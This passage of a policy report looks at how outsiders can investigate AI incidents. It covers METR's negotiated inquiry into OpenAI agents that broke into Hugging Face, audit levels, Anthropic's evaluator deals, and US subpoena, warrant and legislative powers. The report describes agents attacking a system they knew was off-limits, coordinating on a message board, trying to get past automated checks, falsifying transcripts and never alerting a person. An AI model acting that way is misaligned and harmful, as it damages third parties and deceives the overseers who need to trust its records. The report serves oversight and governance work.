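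But investigators seldom need a copy of the weights. They can run every experiment described above on the developer's computers and take away only the results. Casper and colleagues call this *de facto white-box access*, where the investigator can run any process on the model but can't copy its weights. They argue that suitable safeguards can reduce the risk of leaks to about the level developers already accept from common practices. A developer's employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

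That reply is convincing for weights, which are very large files that a developer can keep on its own machines, but weaker for training methods, which an investigator can remember without copying anything. Even a restricted connection carries some risk, because some combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct parts of the model. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

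Investigators could work in four kinds of place, and the ratings below are a rough comparison.

| Arrangement | Theft risk | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises | Low, because the weights stay put and the developer controls the devices | Fast, because the model and engineers are already there | Weakest, because the developer can watch the work and controls the machines |
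| Restricted remote interface | Low to moderate, depending on what it returns | Fast for tests it supports, slow for new ones | Moderate, because the developer can still see the requests |
| Government facility | Higher if the weights move there, because thieves have a second target | Slow, unless suitable computers and cleared staff are ready | Strong from the developer, weaker from the government |
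| Sealed computing environment | Low in principle | Slow at present, because the technology is immature | Strong if neither side can see the other's secrets |

Remote work would go faster if the developer supplied a mock version of the model. Investigators could write and debug their tests on the mock, then submit them to run on the real one.

A sealed environment uses protected hardware to run the investigators' test on the developer's model without revealing the test to the developer or the model to the investigators. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, built with software from the organisation OpenMined, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. It isn't yet practical for rerunning an incident with thousands of long transcripts.

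For most incidents, the developer's premises are the best place to start. Investigators can rely less on the developer by checking the weights against the hash recorded when staff preserved them, bringing their own test code and keeping a copy of every result. A government facility makes more sense when they have reason to suspect the developer might interfere, or when the model is too dangerous to leave with the developer.

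### The levels proposed in "Frontier AI Auditing"

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit of a developer deserves. They estimated the dates below in January 2026, assuming for the top two levels that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | Typical access | Duration | Rough cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Black-box access to several versions, chains of thought, some internal information | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
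| 2, moderate | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of past incidents, staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records across all systems, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

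The levels also differ in how far auditors have to trust the company. At level 1 they take its statements largely at face value. At level 2 they can catch negligence and selective reporting, but they still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. At level 3 they should be able to expose most concealment, and level 4 is meant to withstand a determined, well-funded attempt to cheat.

*Expanding External Access* proposes a separate three-level scale for testing dangerous capabilities before release. It describes the second level as clearly feasible for today's developers. The third level can include white-box access and would probably give evaluators more than 20 working days.

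Neither scale fits an incident investigation exactly, because each ties deeper access to a broader or longer assessment. An investigator may need white-box access to one model for 12 weeks and have no reason to examine the developer's other products. A standing team could instead agree with each developer on access for each question: reruns within days, tests with edited transcripts soon after, and training experiments only if the earlier tests don't establish the cause.

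The agreement should also set out what happens if the developer refuses access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company denies access without adequate justification, as financial auditors can. An investigator working by invitation can't demand access, as the European Commission can for some models. But if a developer says that an incident was a rare accident and won't allow anyone to rerun it, the investigator can at least report that the claim is untested.

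## Investigation by agreement with a private developer

METR and Redwood Research had no legal right to enter OpenAI or see its records. What they could learn about the Hugging Face break-in depended on terms they negotiated with the company, and they kept negotiating while they worked. The terms allowed them to describe the arrangement publicly, so it is unusually well documented for an investigation by agreement.

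### The questions OpenAI agreed to

METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, nine days after the company identified its own models as the source of the attack. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR under contract. Six of their seven questions resembled those in the proposal for incident investigations that METR had published a day earlier. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about the test itself.

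| Agreed question | Answer in brief |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what were they for? | A research prototype not meant for release (about 95% of agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%). |
| What instructions did the agents have? | Each had a hacking task and a warning that only one specified way of solving it would count. |
| What did they do, and in what order? | They set up the main message board on 8 July, found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and got deep into its systems on 11 July. |
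| What was their reasoning? | Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an AI analyst classed 97 as wanting information about the scoring program. Many recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. |
| Did they conceal their actions? | They often tried to get past automated checks but rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Three to six considered alerting a person, and none did. |
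| Did they work together? | About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. |
| Did the test contribute? | Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the required way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. |

The agreement left out three other questions that METR had proposed: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs.

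OpenAI also chose the period the investigators could examine. It ran from 26 June, when OpenAI said a model first gained administrator access to the package server, to 13 July, the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The end date makes sense for an inquiry into that attack, since Hugging Face also says it cut the agents off then. But the investigators could not examine the agents' use of improvised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, or their compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

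These limits left some promising leads unexplored. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many agents accepted assignments from strangers on the board. METR could not pursue this because training was out of scope. It also could not ask whether the prototype had generated training data for models that customers use, or whether agents had used the same board to attack anyone else.

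### What changed with each visit

The investigators could ask OpenAI for data and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, but they could not search its systems themselves or query the prototype.

They began work on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and, late on the last day, the full 1.2 million entries. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data were and had little time to examine the larger sets.

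On 3 August METR sent OpenAI a list of further data that would give more assurance that the investigators had seen all the relevant activity. METR described the list as optional and offered to continue with the existing data, provided it could explain the gaps to readers. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need much more time to assemble everything on the list.

The second visit, on 5 and 6 August, therefore gave the investigators more time with roughly the same transcripts. They decoded files from the board and started tracing messages to their authors, which suggested that most of the activity related to the attack was missing. They said so in their next draft.

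OpenAI repeated the check, confirmed the gap, and on 12 August invited the investigators back to see a fuller set. METR sent a new data request the next day, and OpenAI agreed to most of it within a day. With nearly complete transcripts on 15 and 16 August, the investigators could work out how the agents' joint projects had developed, and they also discovered the falsified records.

If the inquiry had ended on 31 July as planned, the public might never have learned about the falsification. OpenAI deserves credit for extending it twice. METR doesn't explain why the company supplied on 14 August much of what it had declined to assemble on 3 August. The extra time may have made the work feasible, but METR also had some leverage because it was preparing to report publicly that most of the relevant activity was missing. The right to disclose which records are missing can considerably help an investigator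 who cannot demand them.

### Who controlled the report

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. OpenAI and METR tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction, and METR stated at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The marked redactions include details of how OpenAI trained and used the prototype, and how often the agents' test environments reset.

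The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, citing its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases, but they left one excerpt out because they weren't sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it. Much of the evidence about motive consists of what the agents wrote, and readers can't check the investigators' interpretation against the investigators' own paraphrases.

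OpenAI commented on METR's drafts four times in August, which led to factual corrections and changes in structure, emphasis and tone. METR published its report on 26 August, at the same time as OpenAI released its own. OpenAI's report drew on METR's work, but the agreed scope did not include checking the claims in OpenAI's report.

METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits, and OpenAI decided how fast the investigators could use them. An agreement that doesn't guarantee a minimum rate would let a less helpful developer slow an inquiry without refusing any request.

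### How independent the inquiry was

Mother Jones argued in its headline that the assessment did not look independent at all. Online critics said OpenAI got the publicity of an independent investigation without submitting to one. They pointed out that OpenAI could narrow the questions, redact the answers and decline to invite the investigators again. They also complained that three people were too few, and that the exclusions covered some of the most alarming events, in which agents took control of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure.

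In the report, METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI brought in outsiders while its own investigation was still under way, shared more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and let busy staff answer questions. Others defended the inquiry by arguing that a limited outside report is much better than the company's account alone.

The published findings partly support this defence. METR corrected OpenAI's first account of why the agents attacked and reported that some agents had falsified transcripts, so OpenAI did not use its redaction right to remove everything unfavourable about its models. But the investigators could not ask about OpenAI's own conduct, including whether its safeguards were adequate and whether it responded well, so their report provides very little evidence about whether OpenAI acted responsibly, even though it is strong evidence about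 what the agents did.

METR's staff knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. METR acknowledged that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by its substantive claims. The admission is more reason to be cautious about the report's tone and omissions than to doubt its counts of agents and messages. METR had made a similar admission in May about a report covering four companies, so the problem probably comes from depending on invitations rather than from anything particular to OpenAI.

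### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic said on 31 August that it planned to work with METR on an independent review of its own incidents, and in September it announced that the two had signed an agreement. The terms it described are broader than OpenAI's in several ways.

| Term | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned length | Two days on site | Eight weeks |
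| Extension | By invitation, used twice | By mutual agreement |
| Transcripts | Selected from an 18-day period set by OpenAI | Can include periods outside the incidents |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed | Employees may share confidential information |
| Incidents covered | The attack on Hugging Face | Four incidents involving four models |

Eight weeks is much closer than OpenAI's two days to the 12 weeks in the example roster. Access to transcripts from other periods should also let METR examine whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, which it could not do at OpenAI. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but the agreement allows Anthropic to refuse an extension.

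Anthropic discovered its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for the inquiry, so the agreement produced one result before METR had reported anything. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December, although the eight weeks would have ended by late November if they began in September and were not extended. METR published an assessment of Anthropic's research on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was separate from the incident inquiry.

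### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried many of these terms in a project that began before the summer's incidents. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, it assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would deliberately cause harm. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped METR structure and negotiate the agreements.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then decide which of their non-public evidence would appear in the public report. METR sent them a draft of the public report a week before publication, explicitly as notice and not for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information the companies supplied.

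METR also offered a "silent exit", which let a company withdraw without a public announcement. This was a reasonable way to attract volunteers to a pilot, but it would be a bad term for an incident investigation. A developer could admit investigators, see what they were asking about and withdraw, and nobody outside would know that an inquiry had begun.

The report also shows the limits of a redaction statement. Companies removed several interesting details that supported the report's main claims, but METR did not think the removals were important enough to qualify the statement. METR also said that its relationships with the companies had made it relatively slow to contest redactions, and that it sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims.

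### The dispute over who can publish

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. But the Indian Express article *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that, according to two people familiar with the private negotiations, on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

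The companies worried that evaluators working inside one developer could carry its secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures would be awkward for an incident team, because staff might not speak openly with a colleague watching, and the ban would tie up some of the few dozen people who can do this kind of investigation.

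Anthropic announced its new terms on 15 October, when the six METR staff received employee-level access. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

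Anthropic gives newer evaluators less freedom. Those at the lowest of its three levels carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit working on biological risks, started at this level. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it is also in early discussions with Hugging Face. Under that arrangement, a victim of another developer's models would examine Anthropic's.

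METR's agreements over the year show how much the terms can vary, even at one company.

| Work | What METR could see | What the developer could do to the text | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models, raw chains of thought and non-public information at four companies | Withhold non-public evidence | Whether important material was missing |
| OpenAI inquiry, August | Data supplied by OpenAI | Redact any non-public information | Scope, terms and whether redactions mattered |
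| Review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part | That Anthropic made no redactions |
| Review of Anthropic's automated research risks, November | Private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Redact narrow categories | Its objections to a redaction |

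Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the October review appeared after the embedded team had started, but under older terms. Anthropic never used its veto, but a reviewer who knows the developer has one may write more cautiously, and readers cannot see the effect.

A developer with no veto over a review can still redact much of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but publicly disagreed with it by saying the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. However, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, redactions kept METR from giving its more detailed estimates in the related assessment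 of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defence that publishing the causes of the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and show others how to go faster.

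Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing more evidence. She considers a financial-style audit premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and companies do not yet make standard claims that an auditor could verify. If experts haven't agreed on what counts as good evidence, an investigator's private assurance is worth less than it would be in accounting, and other researchers need to see the evidence to develop standards.

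McCandlish's argument is reasonable for details of how to train a better model. It is weaker for most of what an incident investigator needs to publish, such as when an alert went off, who saw it and what an agent did next. The hard cases arise when an incident's cause lies in training. OpenAI's redactions about its prototype are among these cases, and outsiders cannot tell how much the redacted material would have explained.

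### Voluntary agreements with governments

Governments also rely on developers' consent to examine their models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The UK institute also works with developers voluntarily, and later that year the two institutes jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

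These agreements were designed for research and testing, not for finding out why something went wrong inside a company. They are still useful preparation because they give government staff working contacts and some experience with the models. An institute also has its own records when an incident happens during one of its tests. The UK institute could report Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in August because it was running the test. It would have had much more difficulty reporting on the incidents inside OpenAI.

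The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another voluntary arrangement from 2026, commits companies to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. UA.News lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. Companies that signed could find it embarrassing to refuse all outside scrutiny, but so far Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen their own evaluators and negotiated terms with each one.

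### Clauses to agree before an incident

A developer and a standing team could settle most of these disputes in advance, when neither knows what an investigation would uncover. The clauses below address specific problems in the 2026 inquiries.

- Start: Weight theft, loss of control or unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems brings the team in within 48 hours, with no new contract. OpenAI and METR took nine days to reach an agreement after OpenAI had identified its models.

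- Questions: The standard list covers safeguards, training and the developer's own response, as well as the model's behaviour. The team can add a question when the evidence points to one, as it did with the agents' training in collaboration.

- Dates: The team sets the period under investigation and can extend it in either direction. The developer can object in writing, and the team publishes the objection if it narrows the period.

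- Data: The developer explains how it selected each set of records and runs the searches the team asks for. It also reports how many records each search left out.

- Locked models: A named executive can unlock a preserved model for experiments on the developer's premises.

- Staff: The developer frees employees from their confidentiality obligations when they speak to the team, as Anthropic has done. Interviews take place without managers or company lawyers, in line with METR's October proposal for private staff interviews.

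- Computing: The team has a guaranteed minimum processing speed from the first day and can bring in another developer's model to check the analysis.

- Time: The team decides when it has finished, up to a limit of perhaps six months. It does not need the developer's consent to each extension.

- Publication: The developer has seven days to correct facts and request redactions from a short list of categories. The team then publishes, marks every redaction, says whether a finding depends on it and can dispute it publicly. It keeps every draft and all the developer's comments, so that a later inquiry can see what changed.

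- Withdrawal: The developer cannot leave while an investigation is open. If it stops cooperating anyway, the team can announce this and publish what it has already found, subject to the same redactions.

Anthropic has already accepted versions of the clauses on staff and publication, so those are realistic. Seven days should be enough for redactions, since OpenAI finished its last two rounds within five days of receiving METR's draft of 19 August. The clauses on questions, locked models and withdrawal would be the hardest to win, because they would stop the developer from limiting an inquiry once it becomes uncomfortable. A developer might accept them more readily if its competitors signed the same text, since it would not be the only one exposed.

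### If the developer withdraws

Even a well-written agreement depends on the developer's continued cooperation. A company that changes its mind can, within an hour, revoke the team's access and tell staff to stop talking. The team could sue for breach of contract, but a court might take months to order access, and logs kept for 30 days would be deleted before then unless someone had preserved them. A nonprofit that needs access to the company's next model would also have good reason not to sue.

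Some preparation would reduce the damage if the developer withdrew. The developer could send the team hashes of the preserved records in the first hours, which would let the team check later whether anyone had altered the records, but not read them. A better safeguard would be to leave an encrypted copy of the logs and transcripts with an independent custodian, who would give the team the key if the developer withdrew. The developer would have to agree to this in advance and would probably resist including the model weights, so the team might keep the records but lose the ability to run experiments.

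An agreement also gives investigators no way to uncover evidence that a developer deliberately hides. METR discovered the gaps in OpenAI's first set of transcripts by comparing the transcripts with the message board, whose contents OpenAI had also supplied. If a company withheld both, the investigators might not know that anything was missing. An agreement also doesn't bind former employees, cloud providers or test suppliers who haven't signed it. Developers that most want to avoid investigation are the least likely to sign.

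## Legal powers over developers in the United States

A developer can withdraw from an agreement, but it cannot lawfully ignore a court-enforced subpoena or turn away an inspector who has a warrant. American investigators of plane crashes and chemical explosions have long had legal powers to obtain evidence. No federal body has equivalent powers designed for AI incidents, though members of Congress proposed several versions of such powers in 2026.

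### What a strong mandate contains

The NTSB's main powers come from two sections of federal transport law. Under 49 U.S.C. 1113, it can hold hearings, put witnesses under oath, subpoena testimony and evidence, and ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena if someone disobeys it. Under 49 U.S.C. 1134, its investigators can, after showing their credentials, enter property where an accident happened or wreckage lies and do anything necessary to investigate. They can also inspect records, processes, controls and facilities related to the accident, and test the vehicles and parts involved.

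The US Chemical Safety Board, which Congress created in 1990, has similar powers over accidental chemical releases. It can issue subpoenas, order companies to answer written questions, enter a plant after a serious release and take samples. Neither agency can fine anyone, and federal law keeps their conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

In an AI investigation, a subpoena could produce transcripts, change logs and testimony, but it normally covers only material that already exists. Investigators who want to rerun an incident with one condition changed need a power closer to the NTSB's authority to test. A right of entry would matter most in the first days, when staff may be wiping compromised machines.

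Even a strong mandate can take years to enforce. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, the rig's owner, Transocean, refused to comply fully with the Chemical Safety Board's subpoenas, arguing that the board had no authority over an offshore rig. A federal appeals court ruled for the board in September 2014, more than four years after the explosion. An AI developer that deletes its logs after 30 days would no longer have the logs of an incident by then, unless the law required it to keep them during the dispute.

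### When only the company can read the data

A right to obtain data is of limited use if investigators cannot interpret the data. In 2016, the driver of a Tesla Model S died in a crash in Florida while using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. The car had recorded its speed, steering and warnings, but in Tesla's own format, which no commercial tool could read. The NTSB had to rely on Tesla to convert the recordings into usable measurements, and later recommended that regulators require a standard set of data in a format investigators could read.

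The same dependence became more awkward after a fatal Model X crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. As a party to the NTSB's investigation, Tesla had agreed not to publish investigative information without the agency's approval. It published some anyway, stressing that the driver had received earlier warnings and that the car had not detected his hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party that April, though Tesla said it had chosen to leave. The NTSB's preliminary report in June added that the car had sped up from 62 to about 71 miles an hour in the three seconds before the crash.

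After removing Tesla from its investigation, the NTSB could still subpoena the company's records. An investigator who relies on a developer's agreement has no such power. But a subpoena would not have enabled the NTSB to decode the data itself, so a mandate for AI investigations should also require developers to supply the software, documentation and staff needed to interpret their records.

The NTSB is now applying its powers to driverless cars. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into Waymo robotaxis that had repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, and another after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo had already updated its software before some of the Austin cases, so investigators have to establish which version each car was running and why the update did not work. Nobody was hurt in the Austin cases, so that inquiry also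 shows that a body with a broad mandate can investigate near misses.

### What Cruise left out

A case involving Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows what can happen when officials see only what a company chooses to show them. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

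Cruise staff met several government agencies the next day and played a video of the crash. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise later hired, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The staff at the meetings did not mention it because they intended the video to show it, but a poor internet connection disrupted the video in some meetings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had shown it only the part before the car moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency, received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

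Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, errors of judgement and an adversarial attitude towards officials, but did not conclude that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. Federal prosecutors took a harsher view of a written report that left out the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

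The DMV could suspend Cruise's permits, which gave it far more leverage than METR had at OpenAI, but it still went more than a week without the most important part of the record. A power to demand the complete recording on the first day would have helped, but officials would also have needed to ask whether the video covered everything the car did. This problem is harder for AI investigators because they may see only a selection of transcripts from thousands of runs.

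### Warrants and subpoenas

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety inspector wanted to search the non-public areas of an electrical and plumbing business, and the owner refused because the inspector had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner, although Congress had authorised such inspections.

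The decision did not make inspection difficult, however, because an inspector can obtain an *administrative warrant* without evidence of a crime. The inspector can instead present specific evidence of a regulatory violation, or show that the agency chose the business under a reasonable and neutral inspection plan. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the business first, so the inspector can still arrive unannounced.

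*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) is more relevant to records. Los Angeles required hotels to keep information about their guests and show it to police on demand, and a hotelier who refused could be arrested. The Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the requirement to show police the records, because it gave hotels no opportunity for *precompliance review*, in which a neutral decision-maker considers the demand before a hotelier can be punished for refusing it.

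A subpoena normally provides this opportunity, because the recipient can ask a judge to cancel or narrow it. The agency need only show that it is investigating something within its authority and that its demand is reasonably relevant and not too vague. After an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, a request for every transcript from models that used a particular server would probably meet that standard, but a demand for everything a developer knows about training its models might not.

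Evidence could disappear while the judge decides. In *Patel*, the Court noted that police who suspected a hotelier of planning to tamper with the guest register could guard it until a hearing. An AI statute could similarly require the developer to preserve specified records as soon as investigators ask, while leaving a judge to decide whether investigators may read them.

Officials may not need a warrant in an emergency. In *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), the Supreme Court held that firefighters could enter a burning building without a warrant and stay for a reasonable time to find the cause, but that officials needed a warrant to come back weeks later. If AI agents were still breaking into a hospital's systems, officials would have a good argument for entering the developer's premises without waiting for a warrant. Their argument would be much weaker if they were investigating a test that had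 ended the month before.

### Whether frontier AI is closely regulated

The Supreme Court allows some inspections without a warrant in *closely regulated* industries, whose owners can expect little privacy. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a Brooklyn auto junkyard, the Court set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, the inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion well enough to substitute for a warrant.

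In *Patel*, the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. Lower courts have added others, such as commercial trucking. Los Angeles argued that hotels belonged on the list because they needed licences and had to follow rules on sanitation, taxes and prices. The majority disagreed, partly because hotels pose no clear and significant risk to public welfare.

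The case for warrantless inspection on grounds of danger is stronger for frontier AI than for hotels, and the industry's short history need not weaken it. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Court reasoned that a test based only on how long an industry had been regulated would produce absurd results, because a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never be inspected without a warrant.

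The argument's weakness is that the United States barely regulates frontier AI. A gun dealer accepts inspections as a condition of a federal licence, while a developer subject to California's SB 53 mainly has to publish documents and report incidents. A court would therefore probably refuse to treat frontier AI as closely regulated today. That could change if Congress required registration, regular audits and government inspections, but *Burger*'s second condition would still be hard to meet. If a preservation order can stop a developer from deleting evidence, the government would struggle to show that it cannot wait for a warrant.

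The warrant requirement would hinder investigators little, because after an incident they can tell a judge what happened and why they need access, which a routine inspector often cannot do. Including a warrant procedure in an AI investigation law would also remove an obvious ground for developers to challenge the law in court.

### What state AI laws let officials inspect

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the largest developers to report incidents and publish safety frameworks explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. None of the three laws creates a team of accident investigators or gives officials an express right to enter a developer's premises or rerun its model after an incident.

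Illinois goes furthest by requiring large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor might notice that a developer had ignored alerts like the one OpenAI's staff received on 27 June. But an annual audit mainly checks whether a company follows its own framework, and it could happen many months after an incident, by which time the developer may have deleted the logs.

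State attorneys general can obtain evidence more directly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The attorney general can also use the state's general investigative powers to subpoena documents and question witnesses about a suspected violation. New York's attorney general can also issue subpoenas when investigating repeated or persistent illegality by a business.

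These powers are for enforcement investigations. A state attorney general could ask whether OpenAI broke a promise in its framework, but would have little reason to spend months finding out why agents that had never met agreed to work together. An attorney general investigating a suspected violation could still subpoena evidence that a developer had refused to give a safety investigator.

### The FRONTIER Act

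Congress's first proposals of 2026 focused on reporting. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would give developers seven days to tell the Department of Commerce about events such as the theft of model weights or a model's attempt to resist shutdown. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours.

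The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI named its models as the source of the Hugging Face break-in. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports within 72 hours. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is much wider than California's, because it includes unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt. The July break-in would probably have counted as loss of control, although the bill does not define the term.

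The bill would require the Under Secretary to review each developer's report, but it would not give officials the power to issue subpoenas or the right to enter a developer's premises. A report would only have to include the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and anything later regulations require.

The bill does include a less obvious way to investigate. It would require the largest developers to retain an *independent verification organisation*, an outside assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. This duty covers companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Several provisions would work together after an incident:

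- The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to monitor significant changes in risk, including after a critical safety incident.
- The developer would have to give the assessor timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
- The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could then ask to see the unredacted assessment and its supporting materials.

Such an assessor could have examined much of what OpenAI kept out of METR's inquiry, because the bill's assessments cover risk monitoring, governance and how the developer handles the risks it detects. In its report, the assessor would also have to describe any material limit on its access.

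The arrangement would still be a poor substitute for a safety investigation. The assessor would judge whether the developer controls catastrophic risks adequately, not what caused a particular event. The developer would also choose the assessor, subject to licensing rules on conflicts of interest. And the arrangement would take time to start. If Congress passed the bill at the beginning of 2027 and officials took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, there might be no licensed assessor until the second half of that year. Developers could then wait another year before retaining one.

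The penalties are uneven too. A developer that refused to let the assessor in could be fined up to $1 million a day. That is more than a fifth of average daily revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, but a much smaller share for the biggest developers. Violating the clause that lets officials see unredacted materials does not carry this fine, though the Attorney General could still ask a court to order the developer to comply.

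The bill's rule against misleading statements has a similar gap, because it would cover the reports that developers publish when they release a model but not incident reports. If it did, it could fit a case like Cruise's, where staff left out the worst part of the crash, since it would forbid a developer from knowingly conveying a false impression. General federal law on false statements would still apply to incident reports, as it did to Cruise.

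#### Emergency orders without a way to gather evidence

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

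If the developer asked for a hearing on an emergency order, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported it, yet most of that evidence would be on the developer's computers. Officials could draw on incident reports and outside assessments, but they could not demand the transcripts. A subpoena power would therefore make emergency orders easier to justify and help officials recognise when an order was unnecessary.

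The threshold is also high, because the bill defines a catastrophic risk using the same levels of death, injury and damage as California's SB 53. An event like the July break-in would be unlikely to meet it unless officials had reason to expect much worse harm to follow.

#### State laws and the politics of the bill

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The ban on state audit rules expressly covers requirements to provide access to model weights, training data or source code for an assessment. The ban would probably prevent a state from creating its own AI investigation board with such access, even though the federal bill does not create one. State attorneys general could still use general laws, such as those on consumer protection, and could opt in to receive the federal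 reports.

An earlier draft from the same sponsors, the Great American AI Act, would have limited state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The ban in the FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but has no end date. This is a serious drawback if Congress later neglects the subject, because states could not try stronger powers.

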